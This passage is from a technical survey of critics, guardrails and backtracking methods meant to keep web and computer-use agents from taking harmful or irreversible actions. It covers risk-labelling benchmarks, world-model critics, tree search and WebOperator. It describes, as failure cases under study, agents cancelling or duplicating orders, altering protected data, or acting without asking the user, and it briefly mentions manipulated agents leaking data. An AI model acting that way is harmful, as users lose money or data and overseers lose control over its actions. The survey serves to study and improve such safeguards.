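On the cross-action split, GPT-4o-mini found 78.2% of HIGH actions but only 6.5% of LOW actions, while GPT-4o found 42.0% and 73.4% respectively. GPT-4o-mini probably labels many minor changes HIGH, which raises its HIGH recall without any better understanding of websites. An agent that used it might ask the user for confirmation before adding a lamp to the cart. The published results do not break down the errors, so GPT-4o-mini may instead have labelled some of the missed LOW actions SAFE.

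The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, tended to err in the other direction. Zheng and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking on four splits, using both text and screenshots. Extended thinking lowered HIGH recall in six of the eight comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it slightly in one. It also improved recognition of LOW actions in seven of the eight. There are about twice as many LOW actions as HIGH ones, so a model that labels more actions LOW can become more accurate overall while missing more of the HIGH ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models underestimate risk. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more chances to think of a way the user could undo the action, but nobody has tested this.

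The pattern is weaker for o3. It had lower HIGH recall than GPT-4o in five of the eight comparisons, and in two of those the difference was less than one percentage point.

Confusing HIGH with LOW matters less if the user sets the guardrail to stop at both, as Zheng and colleagues allow. The agent would then pause even if the critic rated a purchase LOW instead of HIGH, but it would also pause whenever it was about to change a language setting.

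### Two false alarms

Zheng and colleagues describe two errors. The first comes from an application for a US passport. The candidate action was to tick a box acknowledging the privacy terms. The user could easily untick the box, and nothing would become final until the user pressed "Submit". The annotators labelled the action SAFE, but the model labelled it LOW. Zheng and colleagues report that models often even label such intermediate steps HIGH.

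The second is the booking site's "Checkout" button mentioned earlier, which the model labelled HIGH. In both cases, the model seems to have rated an early step by the risk of the final one, despite an instruction in the prompt not to do so.

The model has to predict what a particular page will do, so more training on button labels would not fully solve this. A model that learned that "Checkout" is harmless would be wrong on any site where clicking it places the order with a saved card. Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics may need better world models to make these predictions.

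Both examples are false alarms. The recall figures show that models also make a more dangerous error, labelling a HIGH action LOW or SAFE, but Zheng and colleagues do not analyse an example.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published WebGuard results for 2026 models, so the scores above show little about how well current models would do.

The closest newer test, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), uses desktop actions. It tested models from late 2025 on 324 actions that people had labelled allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Unlike WebGuard, it gives the model the user's instruction, so the model can recognise an action on the wrong target. It also differs from WebGuard in giving annotators exactly the same information as the model, so it should be possible to work out every label from the input.

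Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Gemini caught about 69% of the unsafe actions, a figure calculated from its other published scores. The same Gemini model had also generated the candidate actions in 217 of the 324 cases, which may have given it an advantage.

Gemini's accuracy fell sharply, to 50.0%, on 58 actions from tasks where the danger depended on the state of the computer. In one such task, the user wants to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites that the agent should leave alone. GPT-5.1 did best on these actions with 56.9%, not far below its overall score. With so few actions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but Gemini's drop is too large to be due to chance.

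A high score on one set of labels may not carry over to another. DeAction, a guardrail for desktop agents, reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own test. On a different test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan measured 58% accuracy, and DeAction caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.

### Critics trained to spot mistaken steps

Other researchers train critics to judge whether an action is a correct step in the task. Public datasets contain many correct steps, recorded from people completing tasks. Wrong steps are harder to find because those people mostly acted correctly.

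To get examples of wrong steps for their critic, GUI-Critic-R1, Wanyan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the screens from successful phone recordings and had it propose actions. They used simple rules to compare each proposal with the recorded action and kept those that looked wrong. The rules sometimes reject an action that would also have worked, so the researchers kept only examples where GPT-4o agreed with the label. This left about 11,000 examples, including both right and wrong actions.

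For about 6,000 of them, larger models also wrote out their reasoning, describing the screen, predicting the action's result and then judging it. These models were not given the correct answer, so that the critic would not learn to justify an answer it had already been given. The researchers kept the reasoning only if it ended in the correct verdict and suggestion.

The critic first learned to imitate these examples and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote six answers for each case, and training favoured the better ones. The verdict accounted for 80% of the reward, a good alternative suggestion for 10%, and the right format for 10%.

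When the researchers trained the critic on randomly chosen actions instead of realistic mistakes, its accuracy dropped to about 50% on both phone tests. Random actions are usually so absurd that a critic learns little from rejecting them.

The full critic was right 69.2% of the time on new phone instructions, 58.8% on unfamiliar apps and 63.1% on web pages. On the web pages, the same model scored 59.1% before training, and GPT-4o scored 68.5%. Training used only phone data and raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points on the new instructions, but by only 2 on the unfamiliar apps and 4 on the web pages.

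Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, created wrong steps by corrupting correct ones. They used four kinds of error that agents often make:

- The agent misses a small change on the screen, so it types before clicking into the box, clicks twice or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
- It lands on an unexpected page and carries on instead of going back.
- It stops before the task is finished or continues after it is.
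- It performs the right type of action on the wrong button.

The resulting dataset had about 160,000 correct and 150,000 wrong steps, of which 18.5% came from websites. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. In a smaller comparison, the untrained model was 58.3% accurate. Training it on 50,000 of the artificial errors raised its accuracy to 60.0%, while training it on steps that GPT-4o had identified as wrong lowered it to 55.4%.

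For the second kind of artificial error, the researchers treat every action except "back" as wrong. But going back does not cancel an order the agent has just placed by mistake, so a critic trained on this rule could approve "back" and reject "Cancel order".

Wu and colleagues also found that their critic sometimes rejected an action that its own explanation supported. They added a small reward for agreement between the explanation and the verdict, which raised agreement from 90.5% to 99.6%. Accuracy was almost unchanged, but consistent explanations make the feedback easier for an agent to use.

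The test has 738 cases from phones, desktops and websites, and half of them are correct steps. People labelled the cases, so an action could count as correct even if it differed from the recorded one.

| Critic | All platforms | Web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 58.8% |
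| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 60.8% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The web part has only 148 cases, so each score on it has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the ranking of the critics there could easily be due to chance. The small trained critic performs about as well as much larger general models, but none of them is reliable.

Accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to how much a critic helps an agent. Wanyan and colleagues tested critics with an agent on 116 tasks on an emulated phone. Adding GUI-Critic-R1 raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, while using GPT-4o as the critic made no difference. The supplement to *OS-Oracle* (2026) reports desktop tests with two agents. OS-Oracle-7B raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 5.0% to 11.6%, but that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B only from 29.2% to 31.0%. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered UI-TARS's success rate from 29.2%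 to 24.2%.

The supplement attributes the small gain to UI-TARS's limited ability to follow feedback. A critic that is wrong a third of the time can also do more harm to an agent that already chooses well, because each mistaken rejection can replace a good action with a worse one.

### A wrong step may be easy to undo

WebGuard labels a click by what it would change, while OS-Oracle prompts its critic to answer yes or no on whether the click contributes to completing the task. The labels below follow from applying both sets of instructions to an example in which a user wants a brass lamp from a shop where all sales are final.

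| Candidate action | Recoverable? | Correct OS-Oracle answer | Correct WebGuard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the page of a steel lamp | Yes | No | SAFE |
| Add the brass lamp to the cart | Yes | Yes | LOW |
| Order the brass lamp | No | Yes | HIGH |
| Order the steel lamp | No | No | HIGH |

Only the last action, ordering the steel lamp, is a serious mistake, and neither label alone identifies it. OS-Oracle gives it the same label as opening the lamp's page, and WebGuard gives it the same label as the purchase the user wanted. A critic that combined both labels could let the agent recover by itself from opening the wrong page, but stop it before it ordered the lamp.

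Grading correctness more finely, or sorting errors by type, does little to show whether an agent can recover from a mistake. *Beyond Binary* (2026) uses four grades: the most efficient action, a useful detour, a wrong action related to the instruction, and an unrelated action. On this scale, ordering the steel lamp would probably score above clicking on the shop's job advertisements, because it resembles what the user asked for. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains its critic on 12 kinds of error, including clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In", which normally wastes only a few seconds.

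Labelling recoverability directly is difficult too. Waghmare and Sufi first labelled the tool that closes a browser R3 (hard to recover), and their reviewer raised it to R4 (irreversible). But in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, all three browsers recovered a draft completely if the page had saved every keystroke on the user's computer. Neither label fits every page, so annotators would need to know how each page stores its text.

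### What a single labelled action leaves out

WebGuard presents each action without the steps that led to it, but a series of small actions can do harm that none of them does alone. If an agent removes 40 items from a wish list one by one, each removal counts as LOW, but the user loses a list that took years to build. Tests that include the agent's history, as OS-Oracle's does, can at least show the critic that the agent has already removed 39 items. The critic still judges only one step at a time, though, and can approve every step on the way to a bad result.

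WebGuard also labels actions without regard to what the user wants. Such labels suit a guardrail that refers every HIGH action to the user, but a recall of 90% then means the system would ask about 90% of risky actions, not that it would recognise 90% of mistakes.

These tests mostly leave out dead ends. For example, an agent that opens a one-time sign-in link too early may be unable to finish the task, but the click looks like ordinary navigation, which WebGuard's definitions treat as SAFE. OS-Oracle might count the same click as a wrong step, but its labels would not distinguish it from a click that only wastes time.

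*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tests a method for predicting, from an agent's steps so far, whether a run will fail. The tests cover 165 tasks in copies of websites and 300 tasks on live ones. They measure dead-end detection only indirectly, because a run can fail without reaching a dead end, such as when the agent overlooks a button or gives up.

To label dead ends, researchers would have to run many capable agents from the state an action leads to and see whether any finishes the task. One success would prove that the state is not a dead end, but repeated failure would only make a dead end more likely. Researchers could run these tests on copies of websites that they can reset, but not on a real shop's site, where they could cancel a given order only once.

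## Task experiments with critics that predict outcomes

A critic's accuracy on labelled actions is a poor guide to how much it helps an agent, so researchers also build critics into agents and count the tasks the agents complete. Many of these critics predict what an action would do and then judge the predicted outcome.

### Propose, predict, score, execute

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, calls the procedure described earlier for WebDreamer "propose–simulate–score". A world model predicts what each candidate action would do, a scoring model rates the predictions, and the browser executes the best candidate.

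For the user who wants a lamp sent to the office, the actor might again propose "Edit address", "Cancel order" and "Reorder". The world model might predict that the first opens an address form, the second leaves the user with no lamp on the way, and the third buys a second lamp. A scoring model that reads these predictions is less likely to choose "Cancel order" than one that reads only the labels.

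The score depends on the world model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that clicking "Cancel order" will open a page of delivery options, the score will be wrong too.

### The first agents of this kind

WebDreamer scores each predicted outcome as complete (1), on the right track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several ratings. The scores are based on whether the predicted steps fulfil the user's request or lead towards it, and the scoring prompt includes a warning that the predictions may be unrealistic. The prompt has no criterion for whether the user would lose anything or could reverse the action, so "Cancel order" could earn 0.5 as the first half of a plan to cancel and reorder.

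Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that executes its first proposal. Both used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Tasks | First proposal | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

The gains are 5 to 14 tasks per benchmark. Any one of the three gains could be luck, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

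An agent that used tree search did slightly better on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%. Tree search tries actions on the site itself and returns to earlier pages if the results are poor. In this experiment, going back meant resetting the site and repeating the earlier steps. A shopping task took 786 seconds with tree search, 179 with WebDreamer and 88 with the simplest agent.

Gu and colleagues also removed the predictions and had the scoring model rate the candidate actions directly. This version was only a little better than the simplest agent, so most of WebDreamer's gain seems to come from the predictions. Predicting two or three steps ahead helped less than predicting one, because the model began to generate useful actions that weren't available on the predicted page.

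Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) begin *Web Agents with World Models* with a mistake that a critic should prevent, in which an agent repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. They first tested whether language models can predict what web actions do. Given a page and an action, four models had to pick the resulting page from two options, and were right about 55% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o picked the correct action from ten options 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page that each action led to.

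They therefore trained a small world model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 14,000 recorded steps. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so the model learned to predict only a short description of what changed. To produce these descriptions for training, a program listed the elements that had appeared, disappeared or changed, and a language model summarized the list.

A second trained model scored the predictions. It was trained to predict the share of a recorded session completed at each step, so in a session that ends with an order, the click that places the order gets the highest target value. The target does not include any information about whether that click can be undone.

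With GPT-4o as the actor, the agent with a world model completed 16.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 13.1% for a standard agent. Tree search completed 19.2% but took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the world-model agent. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the world model raised success from 3.1% to 8.7% on the software-development site but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of search results makes the shopping site harder to predict.

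In a smaller test on 200 tasks, the full agent completed 22.0%. It completed 18.0% when it scored actions without predictions and 14.5% when it used a world model trained to predict whole pages, so a poor prediction can be worse than none. Chae and colleagues also examined 50 wrong predictions and found that 42% included things that would not be there, such as products the shop didn't sell.

### How the WebATLAS critic scores an action

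Neither of these scoring models considers recoverability. Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, describe a critic that does. Their agent has a planner that divides the task into smaller goals, an actor that proposes candidate actions, a critic that chooses between them, and a memory of the website. The critic is a language model that considers five things:

- **Goal alignment:** whether the action advances the user's task.
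- **Recoverability:** whether the agent can still continue or get back from the resulting state.
- **Coherence:** whether the action makes sense at this point.
- **Fit with the plan:** whether it serves the planner's current goal.
- **Outcome risk:** whether it could destroy something or lead to a dead end.

The critic combines these five considerations into one value, V, but Cheng and colleagues give no weights for them. Because V is a total score, enough expected progress can outweigh a risk.

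The agent looks up what an action would do in a map of page transitions it has already seen, instead of asking a language model to imagine the result. Each entry records a page, an action and the page that followed, with a short summary of what changed and which new actions became available. A separate memory holds facts about the site, such as which date format it accepts and which states the agent can't recover from.

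The agent can also look several steps ahead. It takes a candidate action, looks up the next page in the map, proposes actions for that page and repeats this to a fixed depth. It then reduces the value of each simulated path according to how uncertain the steps are:

adjusted value = V × (1 − U₁) × (1 − U₂) × …

Here U₁ is the uncertainty of the first step, U₂ that of the second, and so on. The agent executes the first action of the path with the highest adjusted value.

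Suppose the critic compares two ways of getting the lamp to the office. The agent could click "Edit address" and save the new address, or it could cancel the order and place a new one. The critic gives the second option a slightly higher value because a new order will certainly accept the office address, but the agent is unsure what "Cancel order" does.

| Path | V | U₁ | U₂ | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
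| Edit address, then save | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 |
| Cancel, then order again | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

The agent edits the address, which is the safer choice. But the formula penalised the path that involves cancelling for being unfamiliar, not for being hard to undo. If the agent had seen many cancellations and the uncertainty of both steps were only 0.05, that path would score 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812 and the agent would choose it, even though cancelling would be just as permanent.

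Only V can account for whether an action is permanent, through the critic's judgment of recoverability and risk. The method also sets no minimum score for acting, so the agent always executes something.

### What the map leaves out

When the agent looks up an action it has never seen, the map returns a generic placeholder. The critic then has to judge the action from general knowledge, much as it would without a map. This is most likely with the actions that matter most, because a careful explorer would avoid buttons that delete records or spend money.

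A less careful explorer could itself take irreversible actions. Before the tests, WebATLAS sends several simple agents to explore each site and fill the map. Cheng and colleagues point out that look-ahead avoids irreversible actions because it executes nothing, but the exploring agents execute real clicks. One of the paper's examples of useful knowledge is that an order may be difficult to cancel and refund. To learn this from experience, an explorer has to place an order and try to get the money back.

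Researchers can let explorers click "Cancel order" on a copied site and reset the site afterwards. On a real shop's site, explorers could avoid that button, use a test account, or learn from earlier users' records. Each option limits what the map can contain. A test account, for instance, may have no shipped orders.

Even a complete map can be out of date. An explorer may have received a full refund for cancelling an order before it was packed, while the user's lamp is already on a van. The explorer's refund was observed, not invented by a language model, but it was for a different order and may not apply to the user's.

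### WebATLAS results and ablations

Cheng and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks that other researchers had checked for quality. It completed 63.0% of the tasks, compared with 53.9% for Plan-and-Act, the best earlier agent in their comparison.

Plan-and-Act relied on models trained for particular websites, while WebATLAS explored the sites beforehand without such training. AgentOccam, the agent on which Cheng and colleagues built WebATLAS, is a closer comparison. It completed 47.9% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, and WebATLAS's improvement over it is too large to be due to chance.

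To find out which parts were responsible, Cheng and colleagues added some of them separately to AgentOccam. The counts below come from the published scores for each site, because some of the averages seem to be in the wrong column.

| Version | Tasks completed, of 165 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 77 | 46.7% |
| With a map of raw pages | 73 | 44.2% |
| With a map of summarised changes | 92 | 55.8% |
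| With the planner | 84 | 50.9% |
| Full WebATLAS (summarised map, planner, look-ahead and replanning) | 104 | 63.0% |

The summarised map brought the largest gain, 15 tasks, and the planner brought 7. If these gains added up, the map and planner together would complete 99 tasks, and look-ahead and replanning would account for the other 5. This estimate is rough because Cheng and colleagues did not test the map and planner together without look-ahead. A difference of five tasks could also easily be chance.

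No version removes recoverability or outcome risk from what the critic considers, so a critic that ignored both but knew the sites better could have produced the same 63%. Much of what the map provides, such as which menu contains the sales report, helps an agent finish tasks without making it safer.

The shopping results show no special benefit where purchases are possible. The full agent completed 24 of the 45 shopping tasks, the same number as AgentOccam with only the planner added. On the shop's administration site, the full agent completed 27 of 35 tasks, compared with 20 for the planner-only version.

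Cheng and colleagues themselves want future planners to weigh success against risk, and future tests to include penalties for side effects.

### An agent that can reject every candidate

WebDreamer and WebATLAS always execute their best candidate, even if it is bad. WAC, the agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, can instead reject every candidate and send them back to the actor with reasons.

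When the task looks difficult, the actor first gets advice from the world model. It then proposes several actions, and another model call discards the clearly unreasonable ones. The world model predicts the result of each remaining action, and a judge rates it 0, 0.5 or 1, as in WebDreamer. If the best score is at least 0.4, the browser executes that action. Otherwise the actor proposes more actions, and the agent adds them to up to three of the best earlier candidates.

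Suppose the shop has locked the lamp's delivery address and the actor proposes only "Cancel order" and "Reorder". If the judge scores both below 0.4, its reasons may lead the actor to propose "Contact the shop", which the judge could accept as a step in the right direction.

The protection has two gaps. First, an action passes if the judge rates it as merely on track, which earns 0.5, so a cancellation can pass as part of a plan to reorder. Second, if every candidate is still below the threshold after three rounds, the agent executes the one with the highest score. Stopping at that point and asking the user would be safer.

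The loop also takes more computation than WebDreamer's single round. WAC collects three ratings for each prediction, so a round with three candidates needs three predictions and nine ratings. Three failed rounds would need at least 36 predictions and ratings for one click, plus the calls to the actor. The published experiments do not include running times or token use, so the actual amount is unclear.

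With the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, in every role, the results were:

| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (executes its first proposal) | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

WAC completed about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this rerun, WebDreamer did no better than the simplest agent on VisualWebArena, although it had gained six points there with GPT-4o. The benefit of predicting outcomes evidently depends on the model.

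An ablation on 56 tasks from a classified-ads site tested the rejection loop more directly. WebDreamer completed 18 tasks alone, 19 with the loop, and 20 with both the loop and the world model's advice. With a different model, GLM-4.5V, the simplest agent completed 12 of these tasks, WebDreamer 19 and WAC 21. In that comparison, predicting outcomes added seven completed tasks, and everything WAC added to it contributed two more.

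WAC still completed 20 of the 56 tasks when it began each step with a single candidate instead of several. Feedback may therefore replace some of the sampling and save money, although such a small test could miss a real difference.

The judge's score measures progress on the task, although the paper presents WAC as risk-aware. The experimental results do not include how many actions the judge rejected, how many of those would have done harm, or how many harmful actions it approved. One case study shows that the loop can correct a bad first step, but not how often it does.

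### Checking an irreversible purchase

*From Word to World* (2025) comes closest to testing prediction on an irreversible action. It uses WebShop, a simulated text-based shop where checkout ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before checking out, the agent has a trained world model predict the result. The agent buys the product if the model predicts success and otherwise keeps shopping. The table gives task success rates for four of the seven actors, with different limits on the number of checks.

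| Actor | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven actors did better with checks, but more checks did not always help. The proposed explanation is that repeated checks fill the actor's context with predictions and change how it behaves, which makes the world model less accurate. The two strongest actors gained at most 3 to 4 points, so newer models, which shop better on their own, may gain little in task success from these checks.

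This experiment is more relevant to harm than the others because a wrong purchase always counts as a failure. Even so, it reports only the success rate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* credits the method with "preventing catastrophic actions", which goes further than the data. Consider two invented critics, each tested with the same actor on 100 shopping tasks:

| | Right purchase | Wrong purchase | No purchase |
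|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Critic A | 63 | 10 | 27 |
| Critic B | 63 | 30 | 7 |

Both critics raise the success rate from 60% to 63%. Critic A prevents 20 wrong purchases, though the agent usually fails to find the right product afterwards. Critic B prevents none but helps the agent finish more often. Someone who judged safety by success rate alone could therefore miss Critic A's benefit or credit Critic B with one it doesn't have.

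### Why task success is weak evidence of prevented harm

Most of the experiments above also use benchmarks that can count a harmful run as a success. *WebArena* (2023) checks tasks in two main ways. If the user asked a question, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. If the user asked for a change, a program looks for the expected result in a particular place, such as certain words in a new post. *Secure-CUA* (2026), which uses the same tests, also describes a check of the final page's URL.

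If such a test checks only whether the lamp's order now has the office address, an agent that redirects both the lamp and the coat will pass. Likewise, an agent asked when the user last bought shampoo could cancel an order while searching and still pass by giving the right date. A critic that prevented these mistakes would not raise the success rate.

WebArena Verified, a newer version of the benchmark, instead checks the agent's response and the browser's network traffic, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). Network traffic could reveal an extra cancellation, but only if the test looks for requests that should not be there as well as those that should.

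*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that checks for unwanted changes. Each task lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. For example, if the user wants five invoice emails marked as read, marking a sixth, unrelated email fails the task. The benchmark has 519 tasks on seven copied websites, each of which also has a harder version with complications such as decoy records, server errors or false success messages.

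Yin and colleagues classified failures by six agents that read pages as text on the harder versions. In 18% of these failures, the agent made every required change but broke another rule, usually by altering protected data. This happened in about one run in ten overall, and in about 75 of 519 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's success rate was 44.5%, but it would have been about 59% if the benchmark had checked only the required changes. The agents had no separate critic and the websites were unusually difficult, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. It is still larger than most of the gains from the outcome-predicting critics.

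The gap can also be large on tasks with explicit rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tested three web agents on business tasks with policies, such as getting the user's consent before certain actions. The agents followed the policies in fewer than two-thirds of the tasks they completed.

Failed runs can also do harm, but a success rate counts them all the same. For example, an agent that gives up on the first page and one that cancels the user's lamp order before giving up both count as failures, though only the second did harm. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older desktop software, records whether a run left lasting changes, because an agent can fail a task and still alter files or records.

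Harm is harder to measure on live websites because researchers should not let an agent cause it. In *ClawBench* (2026), people identify the request that would make each task's irreversible change, and software blocks that request before it reaches the server. Blocking it doesn't make other actions on the site safe, so the benchmark leaves out tasks that researchers can't control in this way.

Researchers could use the same method to test a critic by running an agent with and without it, blocking the final request in both cases, and counting how often the request would have bought the wrong product or cancelled the wrong order. They could then remove only recoverability and outcome risk from the critic's prompt and rerun the tasks to see whether those two considerations prevent any harm.

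## Task experiments with search, backtracking and postponed actions

An agent can make a click, look at the result and go back if it was a mistake, instead of predicting what the click will do. If going back always worked, the agent would hardly need a critic to keep it safe.

### Tree search on live pages

Tree search treats the pages an agent could reach as a branching tree, in which each action leads from one page to another. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to improve a language-model agent's results on realistic web tasks with this method. Their agent repeats these steps:

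1. It takes the most promising page it has not yet examined. GPT-4o judges the page from screenshots on the same scale as WebDreamer (0, 0.5 or 1), and the page's score is the average of 20 such judgments.
2. If the score is high enough, or the agent has examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent returns to the best page it found.
3. Otherwise the actor proposes up to five actions, and the agent executes them to see where they lead.
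4. The agent goes back and continues from the next most promising page.

The agent backtracks by resetting and replaying, as described earlier, because the browser's Back button can lose the scroll position and any typed text.

With GPT-4o, search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena's 812. The gain depended on how well the model judged the pages, even though the agent could always go back. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with one judgment per page and 37.0% with 20. It completed 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check replaced the model's judgment.

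### Why search breaks when the server changes

An agent using tree search learns what a button does by pressing it. Suppose the agent with the lamp order presses "Cancel order", sees that the lamp is no longer coming, and goes back to try "Edit address". On a real shop's site, it can reopen the order page, but the order is still cancelled.

The agent's search tree is now wrong as well. It still contains pages that show an open order, and the agent may plan its next steps from them. Repeating earlier actions can also do new harm. If a branch begins with "Reorder", the agent buys another lamp every time it returns to that branch.

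Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed agent would have to keep destructive actions out of the search. They suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, hand-written rules for pages that are off limits, or look-ahead with a world model, as in WebATLAS. All three bring back some judgment of actions before the agent takes them.

Tree search at least allows such a check before each action. Koh and colleagues compare it with an agent that makes several complete attempts and then picks the best. If that agent made five attempts to buy a lamp on a real shop's site, it could place five orders before picking the best attempt.

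### How WebOperator postpones risky clicks

WebOperator, the agent by Dihan and colleagues, judges an action's usefulness and risk separately. GPT-4o first writes a checklist of the steps the task should require. It then estimates which items each candidate action would complete or advance, and the agent turns these estimates into a score without executing anything. The prompt covers only how much an action helps, so the score has no separate penalty for actions the agent can't undo.

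Fixed rules assess the risk. If the user is signed in, they flag any button click, except on buttons that open a menu or have labels such as "Back", "Search" and "Refresh". They also flag typing that ends with the Enter key. Everything else counts as safe, including all link clicks and anything the agent does while signed out.

These rules are fast but crude. They would flag all three buttons beside the lamp, even if "Edit address" only opens a form. They would miss "Cancel order" if the shop had built it as a link, and would also miss a purchase by a guest without an account.

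The agent keeps its candidate actions in a short queue and normally postpones flagged actions until no safe ones are left. It can execute a flagged action earlier if the queue becomes too long or contains more than one flagged action. When the agent trims the queue, it keeps only the flagged action with the highest usefulness score. After a set number of destructive actions, it prefers to finish with an answer if it has one.

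If the three lamp buttons are the only candidates, postponing risky actions has no effect, because the rules flag all three and the agent then chooses by usefulness score. The selection procedure also has no step for user approval, so the agent may postpone cancelling the order and then cancel it without asking.

After executing a flagged action, the agent inspects the network requests. If they confirm that the action changed persistent state, the agent discards every earlier page from the search tree and restarts the search from the current page. This stops it from planning around an order it has already cancelled, for example, though it can't restore the order.

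WebOperator also has a more careful way of going back. In a second browser tab, it opens the nearest earlier page that it can reload reliably by URL, then repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling and filling in fields. Before each step, it checks that the relevant button or field and its surroundings still match those from the first visit. If they don't, it closes the new tab and continues in the old one.

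The second tab protects the page open in the first, but both tabs use the same account. If a repeated click changes something on the server, closing the second tab will not reverse it. The restart after a destructive action is meant to keep such clicks out of the replay, but this works only if the agent has recognised them as destructive.

### WebOperator results and ablations

WebOperator with GPT-4o completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Dihan and colleagues also tested it on a subset of 155 tasks, adding its parts one after another. The task counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

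| Version | Tasks completed, of 155 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no tree search | 85 | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| With destruction handling and checkpoints | 80 | 51.6% |
| With the selection rule | 91 | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a second tab | 93 | 60.0% |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. Destruction handling and checkpoints (pages the agent can reload by URL) left the total number of completed tasks unchanged, because the agent completed four more tasks on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The losses on the map site may come from the checkpoints or from chance. They can't come from mishandled destructive actions, because the site is read-only.

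With the selection rule added, the agent completed 11 more tasks. The rule determines both when the agent may stop and when it may take a risk, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from postponing destructive actions. With only 155 tasks, some of the gain could also be luck.

WebOperator backtracked at least once in about 40% of the tasks it completed on the full benchmark, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. It might have completed some of those tasks without backtracking, since in the smaller test the version without any search completed only eight fewer tasks than the full agent.

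Only about 37% of the rules' flags are correct. That would be a serious problem if every flag interrupted the user, but here a false flag usually just delays a useful click. Dihan and colleagues kept the rules simple to save computation and suggest that a model could make them more precise. A model might recognise that "Edit address" opens a form while "Cancel order" ends the purchase, but the researchers did not test one in place of the rules.

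A missed destructive action does more harm than a false flag, but the published results omit how many destructive actions the rules missed and how many executed actions the user would have regretted. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can postpone risky actions without completing fewer tasks, but not that postponing them prevents harm.

### Why request type is a poor test of irreversibility

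Even the 37% figure depends on treating certain network requests as proof of a destructive action. A POST request often changes something on the server, but the change may be trivial. Adding a lamp to the basket usually sends one, and the user can remove the lamp with another click. Some sites also use POST for searches, which change nothing that matters. So probably fewer than 37% of the flagged actions were irreversible.

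The test can also miss permanent changes. Opening a one-time sign-in link typically sends a GET request, which the test treats as harmless, although the link will never work again.

A GET request can also leak private information, because an agent can put that information in the address it opens. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attacker had manipulated a tool-calling agent and the responsible action could be identified. A rule requiring approval before every action that changes data would have stopped 18 of them. A rule that also restricted outside requests after the agent had read data would have stopped all 29, but catching the other 11 depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak.

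### An agent that decides when to go back

WebOperator goes back when an action from an earlier page looks more promising than the current options. In *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a critique module instead reads the new page after each action, assesses the result and answers "continue" or "rollback". After a "rollback", another model call picks a state from a list of all earlier ones, which can be several steps back. The browser then opens the URL recorded for that state.

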